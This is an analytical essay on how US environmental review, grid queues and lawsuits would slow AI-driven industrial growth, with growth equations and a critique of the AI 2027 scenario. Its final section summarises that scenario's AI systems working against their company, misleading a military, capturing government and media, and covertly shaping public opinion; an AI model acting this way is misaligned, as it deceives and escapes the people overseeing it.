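Energy projects can be quicker than average. Resources for the Future's *How Long Does It Take?* finds that almost two-thirds of solar and wind projects on federal land from 2009 to 2023 completed the formal process in one to two years.

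### Projects that need less review

About 99 per cent of NEPA reviews don't involve an impact statement. Many projects qualify for a categorical exclusion, which an agency uses for types of action that normally have no significant effect. CATF's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) finds that 91 per cent of energy-related federal actions fall into this category. (CATF is the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group.)

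An environmental assessment falls between an exclusion and a full statement. It is a shorter study that can end with a finding of no significant impact. The assessments that the Department of Transportation began and finished between 2021 and 2023 took 9.6 months on average. This average is probably too low for assessments in general, because it excludes any that took more than three years.

These percentages don't measure how much construction avoids a long review, because an exclusion for a minor repair counts as much as an impact statement for a long transmission line. In an industrial explosion, the projects most likely to need an impact statement might also be the ones many factories depend on.

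A lot of construction needs no federal review. According to Resources' *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects*, very little of the growth in American renewable capacity from 2010 to 2023 came from solar and wind farms that went through a NEPA review. The federal figures also leave out much of what a data centre on private land has to wait for, such as a county's decision to rezone the site.

### Grid connections

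*Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025) compiles the interconnection queues of 56 American grid operators and utilities, which together cover about 97 per cent of the country's generating capacity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory publishes the data each year. Once engineers have studied the grid upgrades a plant would need, a developer that accepts its share of the cost signs an interconnection agreement and can then build the plant.

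For plants that started operating in 2024, the median time from grid connection request to operation was 55 months, up from 36 months in 2015 and 22 months in 2008. Among plants completed between 2010 and 2024, the median was 18 months for those below 5 megawatts and 56 months for those above 200 megawatts, the size a large AI data centre would need.

The laboratory's July 2026 edition puts the median at more than five years for 2025, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. Developers who signed agreements that year had typically waited well over three years. Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association, gives a median of 60 months, up from 20 months in 2005.

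The national median may understate the wait in most of the country. Dates are missing for more than a quarter of operating plants, and Texas accounts for 55 per cent of the 2024 sample. Developers in Texas wait about 23 months on average for an agreement, compared with about 35 months for similar requests elsewhere. Texas doesn't require developers to pay for upgrades to the wider network before they connect. Instead, the grid operator tells some plants to produce less when the lines are congested. A different rule can therefore shorten the wait considerably without faster engineering, but developers risk having electricity they can't sell.

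Applying early for a grid connection doesn't help when the operator has paused new requests, because the throughput limit for new applicants is then zero. The grid operator PJM paused its review of new requests from 2022 until 2026 while it worked through a backlog, and California's grid operator accepted no new requests in 2024.

### Requests that developers withdraw

Most grid connection requests never lead to a power plant. Of the 19,510 requests that developers filed between 2000 and 2019, 72 per cent had been withdrawn by the end of 2024 and 19 per cent had produced an operating plant. Most of the rest were still waiting. Measured by capacity, 77 per cent had been withdrawn and 13 per cent was operating.

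Developers had withdrawn 36 per cent of the projects that signed grid connection agreements between 2000 and 2021. *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW* (Wilson, 2026) reports that, among projects that entered the queue in 2020 or later, developers have already withdrawn more than 1,800 gigawatts of capacity. That is more than the capacity of all existing American power plants, about 1,320 gigawatts.

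A high withdrawal rate doesn't necessarily mean that grid operators blocked good projects. A developer might apply at several sites and keep only the one with the cheapest connection, though developers told the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University that they file very few duplicate requests. Over half of those who had withdrawn, suspended or paused projects named the cost of grid upgrades as a significant concern. Solar developers also blamed a weaker outlook for selling renewable energy credits.

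A bill for grid upgrades can stop a project by making it unprofitable. A rich AI company might pay it anyway, so the withdrawal rate for today's developers probably overstates how many of its projects would fail for this reason. Money would help less if the upgrade needed a new transmission line that took several more years to build.

The queues have improved. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that withdrawals slowed to 245 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, compared with 733 gigawatts in all of 2025, and that timelines shortened. Grid operators now ask for larger deposits and more evidence that a developer controls its site. They also study projects in groups, so one withdrawal is less likely to force them to redo another developer's study. Some have opened temporary fast tracks for plants they consider essential to a reliable supply.

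### How long lawsuits last

After an agency approves a project, opponents can ask a court to rule that its environmental review was inadequate. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* covers more than 1,400 NEPA cases in federal district and appeals courts. The median project spent a year and seven months in court, and 7 per cent spent more than six years. Opponents usually filed their first challenge within six months of final approval. For energy projects, the median time from approval to the final ruling was three years.

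Agencies usually won. Only 26 per cent of rulings found a legal flaw and required the agency to revise its analysis.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, an earlier study of 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022, gives an average of 4.2 years from the publication of an agency's environmental review to the end of the case. The average would be shorter if the study counted from the filing of the lawsuit or included cases that ended without an appeal. Of the cases studied, 39 per cent ended within three years of the review and 84 per cent within six.

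Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025) criticises *The Procedural Hangover* for relying on cases with decisions in a commercial legal database. Cases that settle or end without a reported decision may be shorter, in which case *The Procedural Hangover* overstates how long cases take. The data also don't show how many projects opponents could have challenged in court but didn't.

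### How often opponents sue

Estimates of the litigation rate differ enormously because researchers use different denominators. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race) finds that opponents challenged only one in 450 NEPA decisions in court over thirteen years, but it counts all the categorical exclusions for minor work as decisions.

*NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) examines 355 energy and transport projects that completed an environmental impact statement between 2010 and 2018. Opponents sued over 28 per cent of them. The rate was 64 per cent for solar farms, 38 per cent for wind farms and 31 per cent for transmission lines.

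The 28 per cent figure is much more useful than the one in 450 for a company planning a large power line across federal land. The 28 per cent would be a poor guide to the risk for a small factory in an existing industrial park.

Bennon and Wilson also find that sectors with quick reviews tend to attract more lawsuits. Solar projects averaged 2.4 years in review, while new highways averaged 9.6 years and faced lawsuits only 26 per cent of the time. Private investors lose money while they wait, so solar developers may prefer to risk a lawsuit than spend longer in review. Public highway departments can keep revising a study until opponents have little left to challenge. In the summer of 1971, by contrast, state highway departments drafted 423 impact statements, most of them under 15 pages long.

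An AI company would probably behave more like a solar developer, since a year's delay would be very expensive for it. If a government hurried to help, the rushed reviews could themselves draw lawsuits. In 2010, the federal government fast-tracked 24 solar, wind and geothermal projects so that they could qualify for economic stimulus funding. Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* reports that plaintiffs challenged ten solar and three wind projects from this programme, arguing in part that the hurry had led to inadequate reviews and too little consultation with tribes. The Bureau of Land Management, which handled most of these projects, faced hardly any such suits after early 2014.

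Speed may not have been the only cause of the lawsuits. These were among the first very large solar projects on public land, and developers later became better at avoiding sensitive sites. Opponents may also have given up because they kept losing.

### Time in court and actual delay

A three-year lawsuit does not necessarily delay a project by three years, because construction can often continue during the case. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* identifies lawsuits over 12 of 32 solar projects and 8 of 16 wind projects that completed impact statements. Four of the 12 solar projects were operating before the appeals courts issued their final decisions.

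Resources for the Future finds that wind and solar projects challenged in court took about as long to develop as those that were not. But lawsuits caused or contributed to the end of three projects, and six more were delayed significantly because their developers wanted a final ruling before going ahead.

This makes it hard to accept the Breakthrough Institute's claim that litigation delayed energy projects by 3.9 years on average. The institute seems to count all the time until the courts finish as delay, including time when builders could work. Still, the comparison between projects with and without lawsuits covers only a few dozen projects, and it can't show how quickly the challenged projects would have opened without the lawsuits.

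Lawsuits can also cause delays that don't appear in court records. An agency that expects a lawsuit may take an extra year on its study, lenders may withhold money until the deadline for suing has passed, and some developers may never apply. Legal Planet suggests following all proposed projects in a category from the start to see how many reach court, but this would still miss projects that were never proposed.

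### Unfinished projects distort the averages

Bennon and Wilson checked the status of their 355 projects as of autumn 2022, at least four years after each project's impact statement was complete. About 47 per cent were finished, so a study of finished projects alone would leave out more than half. About 24 per cent were under construction, 16 per cent hadn't started construction, and developers had cancelled 14 per cent.

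Leaving out cancelled projects could bias the average wait in either direction. If developers abandon the projects with the longest waits, the average for completed projects understates the wait a new applicant faces. But some developers cancel because they lose a customer or run out of money, and their projects might have received approval quickly.

Bennon and Wilson find that projects with lawsuits were more likely to be cancelled. Projects with long reviews were also cancelled more often, but this link disappears when Bennon and Wilson account for projects that still had no formal decision at the end of the study period. A few projects stuck in review may have produced most of the link.

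Unfinished projects create another bias, which would get worse in a fast-growing economy. Suppose half of all applications take two years and the other half take six, and the number of applications doubles every year. The true average is four years. But among approvals issued this year, quick ones outnumber slow ones by 16 to 1, because the slow ones were filed four years earlier than the quick ones, when there were only a sixteenth as many applications. This year's approvals therefore took an average of only 2.2 years.

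When an agency clears a backlog, it finishes many old cases at once, so the average time for completed cases rises even as the system improves. Correcting for this requires including reviews that are still under way, and the Council on Environmental Quality recommends a method called survival analysis for doing so. Neither the council's medians nor those in *Queued Up* include this correction.

### How much of the wait approval causes

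The delay caused by an approval process is only the time a project would save if approval were instant. Suppose a solar company needs three years to get a grid agreement, and two and a half years to find a buyer for its electricity and arrange finance. If it does both at the same time, instant approval would save it only six months.

In the grid data, the median time from agreement to operation was 35 months for plants that opened in 2024, up from 19 months for those that opened in 2015. Subtracting those 35 months from the 55 months between request and operation leaves 20 months for studies and negotiations, or about 36 per cent of the total. This estimate is rough, because the two medians come from different sets of plants and medians don't generally add up. The figures for 2025 suggest a share of about 60 per cent, since developers waited well over three years for agreements and more than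 five for operation.

Neither percentage reflects approval alone, because some developers use the wait for an agreement to look for customers, and some still need permits after signing. In California, the typical solar project completed since 2018 took more than four years to open after getting an agreement. Rand and colleagues attribute this largely to problems with power purchase contracts, permits and unfinished transmission lines.

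In a survey by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, developers named grid connection most often as a cause of delays to both wind and solar projects, according to Inside Climate News' *Community Opposition and Grid Challenges Slow the Pace of Renewable Efforts*. Community opposition and restrictive local rules were also among the top three causes of delays and cancellations. One weakness of such surveys is that developers may find it easier to blame the grid operator than their own planning.

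Hering and Good (2022) reported that supply-chain problems and trade barriers had also forced American developers to delay more than 11.4 gigawatts of wind, solar and battery projects. In the queue data, the time from request to operation includes a company's wait for a transformer, even if the company already has every permit.

Environmental review probably accounts for less of the total time than many people assume. Resources for the Future finds that much of the time spent developing renewable energy projects falls outside the formal NEPA process. But approval could take up a larger share of the time for an AI company, which might fund a power plant itself and use all the electricity, and so not need to find lenders or customers. The company would then have less to do while it waited for a permit, so a faster permit would save it more time.

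### Power lines, mines, chip factories and data centres

Transmission lines are the best-measured of the other projects an industrial explosion would need. The 42 lines in Bennon and Wilson's data spent an average of 3.8 years in review, and 31 per cent were still in development as of 2022.

There is much less evidence on mines. Four coal mines averaged 7.0 years in review, and four mines for other materials averaged 4.6. A single slow case could change these averages by a year or more, so they show only that mining reviews can take a long time. The averages for nuclear plants (6.3 years) and gas plants (1.7 years) have the same problem, because each covers only two plants.

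John VerWey's study, which Epoch AI used for GATE, gives 1.6 to 2.2 years for building a chip factory, but this doesn't include the time needed for approval. The median time for federal reviews would be a poor substitute, because a chip factory on private land needs an impact statement only if a federal agency funds or approves it.

*Queued Up* covers power plants and batteries applying to supply the grid, so it doesn't measure how long data centres and other large users wait to draw electricity from it. It also leaves out power plants that serve a site directly without connecting to the transmission network. The five-year figure applies indirectly to a data centre that has to wait for a new power plant on the grid, but one that can use spare capacity might connect much sooner.

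All these approval figures are American, and applying them to Britain, the rest of Europe or China would be unwise because planning systems differ in who may object and how much power local authorities have. Even within the United States, the gap between Texas and other regions shows how much the rules can change the wait.

The older American figures are also becoming less reliable. The *NEPA EIS Dashboard* (2026) lists several changes in 2025, including the repeal of the council's binding regulations and a new law that lets developers pay extra for a one-year deadline on an impact statement. A Supreme Court ruling in May 2025 is likely to change how judges handle challenges to environmental reviews, according to Steptoe & Johnson's *Infrastructure Projects Win a Victory in the U.S. Supreme Court*.

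The table gives the figures by project type. The review times from Bennon and Wilson are averages for projects that needed a full impact statement, with the number of projects in brackets. These times don't include local permits or grid connections.

| Project | Approval lag | Construction time | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any project with a full federal review | Median of 2.2 years in 2024 | Not measured | Council on Environmental Quality |
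| Power plant or battery, grid agreement | Median of well over 3 years in 2025 | Up to about 2.9 years, including other delays after the agreement | American Public Power Association; Rand and colleagues |
| Solar farm | 2.4 years (22) | Not measured separately | Bennon and Wilson |
| Wind farm | 3.6 years (13) | Not measured separately | Bennon and Wilson |
| Gas plant | 1.7 years (2) | Not measured separately | Bennon and Wilson |
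| Nuclear plant | 6.3 years (2) | Not measured separately | Bennon and Wilson |
| Transmission line | 3.8 years (42) | Not measured | Bennon and Wilson |
| Pipeline | 2.1 years (18) | Not measured | Bennon and Wilson |
| Coal mine | 7.0 years (4) | Not measured | Bennon and Wilson |
| Mine for other materials | 4.6 years (4) | Not measured | Bennon and Wilson |
| Chip factory | Not measured | Average of 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region | VerWey |
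| Data centre | Not measured | Not measured | None of these datasets |
| Lawsuit over a federal review, if there is one | Median of 1 year 7 months, which may overlap with construction | Not applicable | Breakthrough Institute |

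## Putting measured delays into a growth equation

A short equation gives a rough idea of how waits of two to five years, like those measured in the United States, would affect an economy that could otherwise double in less than a year. The results below are illustrative arithmetic, not a published forecast.

Suppose an economy reinvests everything it makes, and its capital K would grow at the rate g₀ if new factories worked as soon as someone paid for them. Now suppose that everything it makes has to sit idle for T years first. What starts working today is then what the economy made T years ago, so:

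dK/dt = g₀ × K(t − T)

If K grows steadily as e^(gt), this becomes g × e^(gT) = g₀, the same formula that Binder uses for construction lags.

Economists call this a time-to-build model. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), a survey of the mathematics, describes a version where output depends on the capital an economy had a fixed time earlier. This version follows Bambi's *Endogenous growth and time-to-build* (2008), which proved that such an economy has exactly one steady growth path and oscillates as it approaches that path.

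For g₀, the table uses 0.788 a year, Binder's rate for an automated economy that runs its plants at emergency hours.

| Delay T | Growth rate g | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.788 | 120% | 0.9 years | 2,640-fold |
| 1 year | 0.485 | 62% | 1.4 years | 128-fold |
| 2 years | 0.373 | 45% | 1.9 years | 42-fold |
| 5 years | 0.239 | 27% | 2.9 years | 11-fold |
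| 10 years | 0.160 | 17% | 4.3 years | 5-fold |

A five-year delay cuts ten years of growth from 2,640-fold to 11-fold. The economy then grows by an average of 27 per cent a year, slightly below the 30 per cent that Erdil and Besiroglu require for explosive growth. Growth would stay above that threshold only if the delay were shorter than about four years. Even the 17 per cent in the last row would exceed China's catch-up growth, which Erdil and Besiroglu put at about 10 per cent a year sustained and 15 per cent in single years.

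A fixed wait slows growth more than the gradual delay in Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix, where some investment starts producing immediately. With the same g₀ and a typical delay of five years, their formula gives a doubling time of 2.2 years, compared with 2.9 for a fixed wait. With a typical delay of ten years, it gives 2.9 years, compared with 4.3.

### Better robots don't shorten the wait

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses this kind of equation to explain why delays matter more as production gets faster. When the delay is short compared with the doubling time, growth stays close to g₀. When it is long, growth depends mainly on the delay, and improving the factories hardly helps.

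This is because each generation of factories can help build the next only after the delay. With a five-year delay, capital grows 3.3-fold every five years. If better technology doubled g₀, the doubling time would halve in an economy without delays, but would fall only from 2.9 to 2.2 years with the five-year delay.

Binder's central estimate in that part is a growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. To get there, he assumes industries produce differently, for example without offices and with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. He also treats advanced AI as "eliminating regulatory time entirely" and cuts the physical work to the fastest times anyone has demonstrated.

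That assumes that governments waive approval, which is stated openly but easy to miss in a discussion of construction times. The assumption matters most here, because an economy that could double in six months loses far more from a two-year wait than one that needs a year to double. So the estimate of four to eight months shows how fast production might grow if governments stopped requiring approval or gave it instantly, but it isn't evidence that they would do either.

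### Waiting for a permit ties up little capital

The equation treats a permit as if a company bought all the steel, concrete and machines for a factory and then left them in a field until the approval came. Real companies commit most of the materials later. If only a share s of the capital has to wait, the equation becomes:

g × (s × e^(gT) + 1 − s) = g₀

Structures make up about half of the capital in Binder's model. If a two-year delay applies to them but not to equipment, s is 0.5 and the economy doubles every 1.5 years instead of every 1.9. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the same case with Binder's full model, which has hundreds of industries. The result is a growth rate of 0.49 per year, or a doubling time of 1.4 years, which is fairly close to the simple equation's 1.5.

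The share is much smaller for permits. *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Christiano and Todd, 1996) describes a planning phase in which companies draw up designs, arrange finance and obtain permits. This phase takes about a third of a project's total time but uses few resources. In one set of 25 industrial projects cited in the paper, companies spent less than 5 per cent of the total cost in the first three months.

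| Share of capital that waits | Two-year wait | Five-year wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |
| Half (structures only) | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 5 per cent (mostly planning costs) | 1.0 years | 1.4 years |

A five-year wait that ties up 5 per cent of the capital slows growth about as much as a one-year wait that ties up all of it. The 5 per cent is a guess and could be too low, because a company that waits five years may spend more on deposits, lawyers and land than one that has just started planning. At 10 per cent, the doubling time would be 1.6 years.

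This makes Forethought's claim that output could double roughly every year under "heavy regulation" more plausible than it seems from the first table. An economy could come close to that pace even if permits took several years. But the calculation also assumes that companies apply years before they need the permits and that the authorities can handle all those applications.

### What early filing would require

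If the economy doubles every year and approval takes five years, applications filed now have to cover 2⁵, or 32, times as much capacity as the authorities are approving now. Pending applications would total 62 times this year's approvals, because they would include everything due for approval over the next five years (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32).

Filing early is hardest for the fastest-growing economies, which also have the most to gain from it. With a doubling time of 1.4 years, new applications would have to cover about 12 times the capacity being approved, compared with about 3.3 times for a doubling time of 2.9 years.

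Interconnection.fyi reports that American power projects totalling 1,919 gigawatts were waiting for a grid connection at the end of June 2026, compared with about 1,320 gigawatts of existing power plants. Doubling that existing capacity every year for five years would take about 40,900 gigawatts of new capacity. With a five-year wait for connection, developers would need to have requested all of it already, and it is 21 times what the queue holds.

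That assumes every project gets built. If only 13 per cent of the requested capacity began operating, as Rand and colleagues found for older requests, developers would have to request nearly eight times as much as they needed. A rich AI company would probably give up on fewer projects, but it might file more speculative requests, because it wouldn't know five years ahead what it would want to build.

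Developers often abandon plans outside the power industry too. Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein (2024), in *On Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags*, tracked about 260,000 American offices, shops, hotels, warehouses and apartment buildings. Projects that reached construction had spent about a year and a half in planning, weighted by value. Developers abandoned about 40 per cent of projects before starting to build. A revised version, *Shovel Ready Projects and Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags*, puts the share at nearly half. If developers abandoned four in ten factory plans before construction, the 32-fold requirement would become 53-fold.

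Large projects probably have to be planned furthest ahead. Millar, Oliner and Sichel (2012), in *Time-to-Plan Lags for Commercial Construction Projects*, find an average planning time of about 17 months, or more than 28 months when projects are weighted by size. Neither study covers factories or power stations, and planning includes design and finance as well as permits, so these figures are only a rough guide to delays in an industrial explosion.

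Grid operators have introduced stricter deposit and site rules, which also make early filing harder. A company applying for 32 times what it now builds would look much like the applicants those rules are meant to deter, and it would have to pay deposits on the full amount.

### Why a limit eventually does more than a delay

A delay slows exponential growth, but a fixed yearly limit on approvals turns it into growth in a straight line.

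In the next table, every economy starts with a capacity of 1. The limit allows 1.2 units of new capacity a year, the amount the unrestricted economy would add in its first year. The delay applies to all capital, as in the first table, and the economy is already on its steady path. The local ban covers places with nine-tenths of the starting capacity, and the remaining tenth keeps growing at full speed.

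| After | No restriction | Five-year delay | Limit of 1.2 a year | General ban after year 3 | Local ban from the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 10.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 years | 51 | 3.3 | 7.0 | 10.6 | 6.0 |
| 10 years | 2,640 | 10.9 | 13.0 | 10.6 | 265 |
| 15 years | 136,000 | 36 | 19 | 10.6 | 13,600 |

The largest numbers are only illustrations of compounding. Erdil and Besiroglu find that land and energy would allow world output to grow at least a hundredfold, so other constraints would probably appear long before an economy grew 136,000-fold.

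For the first eleven years, the delay holds the economy back more than the limit does. After that, the limit holds it back more, and the gap keeps widening. Under the limit, the first doubling takes ten months, and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. Once the limit binds, a longer delay hardly matters, because it shifts the whole line a few years later without reducing its slope.

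This limit is also extremely generous, since few planning systems could approve more than the country's entire existing capacity every year. If the authorities could approve only a twentieth of that capacity each year, the first doubling would take twenty years. If plants lasted twenty years and their replacements also needed approval, growth would stop at 24 times the starting level even under the generous limit, because every new permit would then go towards replacing an old plant.

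All these figures assume that companies can't get round the limit by building larger or more productive plants.

### Bans and places to go

A general ban fixes capacity at whatever level it has reached, so its exact date matters a lot if growth is fast. In the table, a ban after three years holds the economy at 10.6 times its starting size, but a ban after two years would hold it at 4.8 times.

A ban delays growth much less if it leaves some places open. If a tenth of the economy stays open, that part needs 2.9 years to grow tenfold and reach the whole economy's original size, so the ban delays the whole economy by about three years. Even if only a hundredth stayed open, the delay would be less than six years. Permission in one place can therefore affect long-run growth more than bans in many others.

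This depends on the open places having everything they need. A small country that welcomed robot factories might lack ore, water or chipmaking machines, and would have to import them from places that had banned new plants. The open places would also have to stay open. If one grew tenfold in three years, it would have ten times as many factories near people's homes, and its residents might start to object.

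### The first years

The steady growth rates above describe an economy that has been growing for a while. The wait is harder to avoid at the beginning, because the applications for the first robot factories would need to have been filed five years earlier.

Suppose an economy has been standing still and then begins to reinvest everything, with a five-year delay on all capital. Nothing new opens for the first five years. The first doubling takes 6.3 years, including that wait, and the next three take 2.5, 3.3 and 2.7 years. After that the doubling time settles towards 2.9 years. Bambi describes these waves, which arise because the factories that open in one burst later produce another burst.

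After fifteen years, this economy is about 17 times its starting size, compared with 36 times on the steady path. With a two-year delay, the first doubling takes 3.3 years, while later ones take 1.9. A slow start like this could lead an observer to underestimate how fast the economy would later grow.

How much an economy can grow in these years depends largely on sites that already have approval. Glancy and colleagues find that construction responds more to rising property prices in cities with more projects in planning, because some of those projects are nearly ready to build. Rising prices also make developers less likely to abandon a project. An AI boom might therefore revive many stalled projects, which would help growth before any new application was approved.

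But that reserve would not last long in an economy growing at full speed. Enough approved sites to double existing capacity would run out in under eleven months. If electricity had to grow as fast as everything else, and developers built only 13 per cent of the projects in today's American grid queue, those projects would cover less than three months of growth. Building all of them would cover about fourteen months. Many of these projects still need studies or permits, so the real reserve is smaller.

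Growth can also start in existing factories. Running them for longer each day requires no new site and speeds up growth considerably in Binder's model. However, a plant that accepted an emissions cap to avoid a stricter air permit might first need a new permit. Factories can also convert to other products, but electricity, the slowest-growing industry in the model, is hard to expand inside old buildings.

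Equipment backlogs would add to the early wait. In the third part, Binder counts the three months it takes to make a power transformer but leaves out the years that buyers wait behind other customers, because a backlog isn't part of the time needed to build one. That makes sense for the steady growth rate, but in the first years buyers can't avoid the existing backlog until someone builds more transformer factories.

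### What the equations leave out

All these calculations keep the rules fixed, although rules can change before a project finishes going through them. Federal regulators adopted major changes to grid connections in 2023, and these took effect in most regions the following year, according to the American Public Power Association. Wilson reports that seven regional grid operators removed 460 gigawatts from their queues between 2023 and 2026. A developer who applied in 2021 and waited five years would have seen the process change during that time.

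If a government cut the delay from five years to two, the doubling time in the first table would fall from 2.9 to 1.9 years. Rules can also get stricter, and a single new public hearing requirement could add back part of the delay. The equation gives the effect of either change on the doubling time, but it doesn't estimate how likely each change is.

A single value of T also hides differences between places. If half of all capital waits two years and the other half eight, the average wait is five years, but the economy doubles every 2.5 years instead of the 2.9 implied by a uniform five-year wait, because the half with the shorter wait keeps compounding. If companies could move all their capital to places with two-year waits, the doubling time would approach 1.9 years. Using the average can also overstate growth when one project depends on another. If a factory's permit takes two years but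 its power line takes eight, the factory can't operate until the line is ready.

The last omission is AI's effect on T. AI systems could draft an environmental study much faster than consultants can, and help an agency check it. This would shorten T, but not the fixed periods for public comment or the wait for a court date. Opponents could use the same systems to write objections and lawsuits, and if applications became easier to prepare, developers might flood agencies with requests for sites they didn't seriously intend to use.

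AI could do more to raise the throughput limit. If it let agencies approve ten times as much capacity each year, the economy in the table would reach 121 times its starting size after ten years instead of 13. Growth would still be linear, though faster, unless the limit kept rising. AI reviewers running on ever more chips might keep raising it, but only if the law let them decide on approvals.

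## Written scenarios of rapid takeoff

The growth equations show how much an economy would gain if a government cut its approval times, but not why a government would do it. A scenario is a story that follows events month by month, so the writer has to decide who changes the rules and when. A good scenario can show that a sequence of events is consistent, meaning that people have reasons for what they do and factories are used only after there has been enough time to build them.

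A scenario can't show how likely its sequence of events is. If a story depends on ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance of happening. Extra detail makes a story more convincing but also adds more things that could turn out differently.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next, starting over many times until they had a story they found plausible. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggests reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one in five chance that events move at least this quickly. His estimate covers the speed of the whole story, not any particular political decision in it.

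### The zones in AI 2027

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In October 2027, a committee of executives and officials learns that OpenBrain's most capable AI, Agent-4, may be working against the company. The story has two endings, depending on how the committee votes.

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs its successor, Agent-5. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. By mid-2028, AI is transforming the economy, and both governments create networks of special economic zones, where industry faces lighter rules, to speed up their military buildup. AI acts as central planner there, and "red tape is waived". Investors put trillions of dollars into the zones, and people who have lost their jobs come for the high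 pay. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer systems, but this does not delay the zones. In February 2028, the American president decides to race China instead of making a deal. Both countries announce zones "without the usual red tape", and these are running by May.

OpenBrain gets its first robot factories by converting car plants. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a tenth of its car factories could make perhaps 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then and can buy these plants with a fraction of 1 per cent of its shares. Production is projected to reach a million robots a month by the middle of the year, counting autonomous vehicles and assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids.

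The million robots a month in AI 2027 equal 12 million a year, which is within the range Epoch AI finds plausible for humanoid robots by 2030. The date by which the scenario reaches that rate is therefore more surprising than the number of robots.

The rise from 100,000 to a million takes only a few months. If output doubled once a year, the same rise would take 3.3 years, so most of the early growth has to come from converting existing factories, and little of it from robots that build robots. Converted car plants already have sites and buildings, so the waiver matters less in those months than it first appears to. It matters more once the robots need new factories. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the zones could then double their output in about a year on their own, or faster by trading with the rest of the economy.

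They support the one-year figure with Tesla's Shanghai plant, which probably weighs well under a million tons and makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year. ​

This seems like weak evidence about a whole economy, because the plant assembles steel, glass and batteries that other factories made. Binder's input-output tables include those other factories and the mines that supply them.

### Public opposition in the two endings

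In both endings, the public turns against AI in October 2027, after a newspaper reveals the suspicions about Agent-4. A fifth of Americans call AI the country's most important problem.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, public anger fades because Agent-5 helps officials manage the job losses and politicians pay displaced workers generously. When the special economic zones fill up in late 2029, governments create more around the world, which is "not a hard sell" because early investors have become trillionaires. By 2030, the robot economy needs land where people live. *AI 2027* says that expanding there would have sparked resistance earlier, but by then AI has captured government and media and easily gets permission.

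Opposition lasts longer in the slowdown ending. Public pressure helps persuade the committee to slow down, and in March 2028 most voters still want AI to stop. The zones open two months later anyway. The government then releases an AI model with secret instructions to improve public sentiment, and a treaty with China in July improves it further.

In the scenario, public anger can help shut down the world's most capable AI, but it doesn't delay any robot factories. Local opponents today have nearly the opposite powers, since they can block a factory at a zoning vote but have no say in which AI model a company runs.

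### Is the waiver argued for?

Kokotajlo and colleagues give both governments reasons to create the zones. Each fears the other's weapons, investors expect enormous profits, and in the race ending a superhuman AI lobbies for them. They don't say which law overrides state permits and county zoning, or why nobody sues.

In the slowdown ending of "AI 2027", the president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, to move rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain. A footnote explains that this is possible because the companies' leaders cooperate and don't file lawsuits, but there is no such footnote for the special economic zones.

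The nearest thing to one concerns an earlier part of the story. In the notes to the online edition, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to step in, and that the White House can help AI companies by cutting red tape and overriding state laws. This gives reason to expect little federal resistance, but counties and states issue many of the approvals a factory needs.

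Other rules stay in force in the race ending, where new medicines still move "excruciatingly" slowly through the American drug regulator, though faster than ever before. The waiver for factories is therefore an assumption, but governments would have a plausible motive for granting it. The story would unfold much more slowly if they treated factories the way they treat medicines.

### Kokotajlo's defence

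An 80,000 Hours interviewer asked Kokotajlo how much lobbying, regulation and people's slowness to adopt new technology would slow the robot economy. "Enormously," he replied, adding that this is why the change takes a whole year in AI 2027.

He explained that the team started from how fast the American economy converted to war production in the Second World War, and guessed that superintelligent managers could do it about five times faster. Kokotajlo argues that if Elon Musk can build twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. He says the estimate already accounts for regulation, because the wartime economy had similar bottlenecks and people overcame them.

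The forecast therefore includes approval times implicitly, through its historical data, but those data come from a country at war, a quarter of a century before the National Environmental Policy Act. As with Willow Run, the evidence shows how fast a country can build once its government has decided to, but not whether the government will decide to.

Kokotajlo also applies the fivefold speed-up to every kind of delay. Suppose a wartime conversion took 30 months, including 6 months for approvals. At five times the speed, it would take 6 months. If AI sped up everything except the approvals, it would take almost 11 months. If the approvals took two years instead of six months, the conversion would take more than two years.

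His peacetime example is better evidence on permits. The computing power that AI companies use for training has grown about threefold a year under existing rules. But this growth happened while companies could still choose among many sites and data centres used a small share of the country's electricity.

Kokotajlo expects a wartime level of effort because a country that lets its rival build a robot army alone would lose wars. He accepts that international regulation could slow the buildout, but doesn't expect any. His team also ran war games in which people played the American president, the Chinese leadership, AI companies, allies, the public and the AIs. He says there was strong demand for some kind of deal in probably most of them. The roles he lists don't include a court or a local government, so no player was responsible for granting or refusing permits.

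A critic in the video accompanying the interview argues that the public would accept neither ending, and that either would require people's democratic influence to collapse completely. A near-complete collapse does happen in the race ending, but only after the first zones are running.

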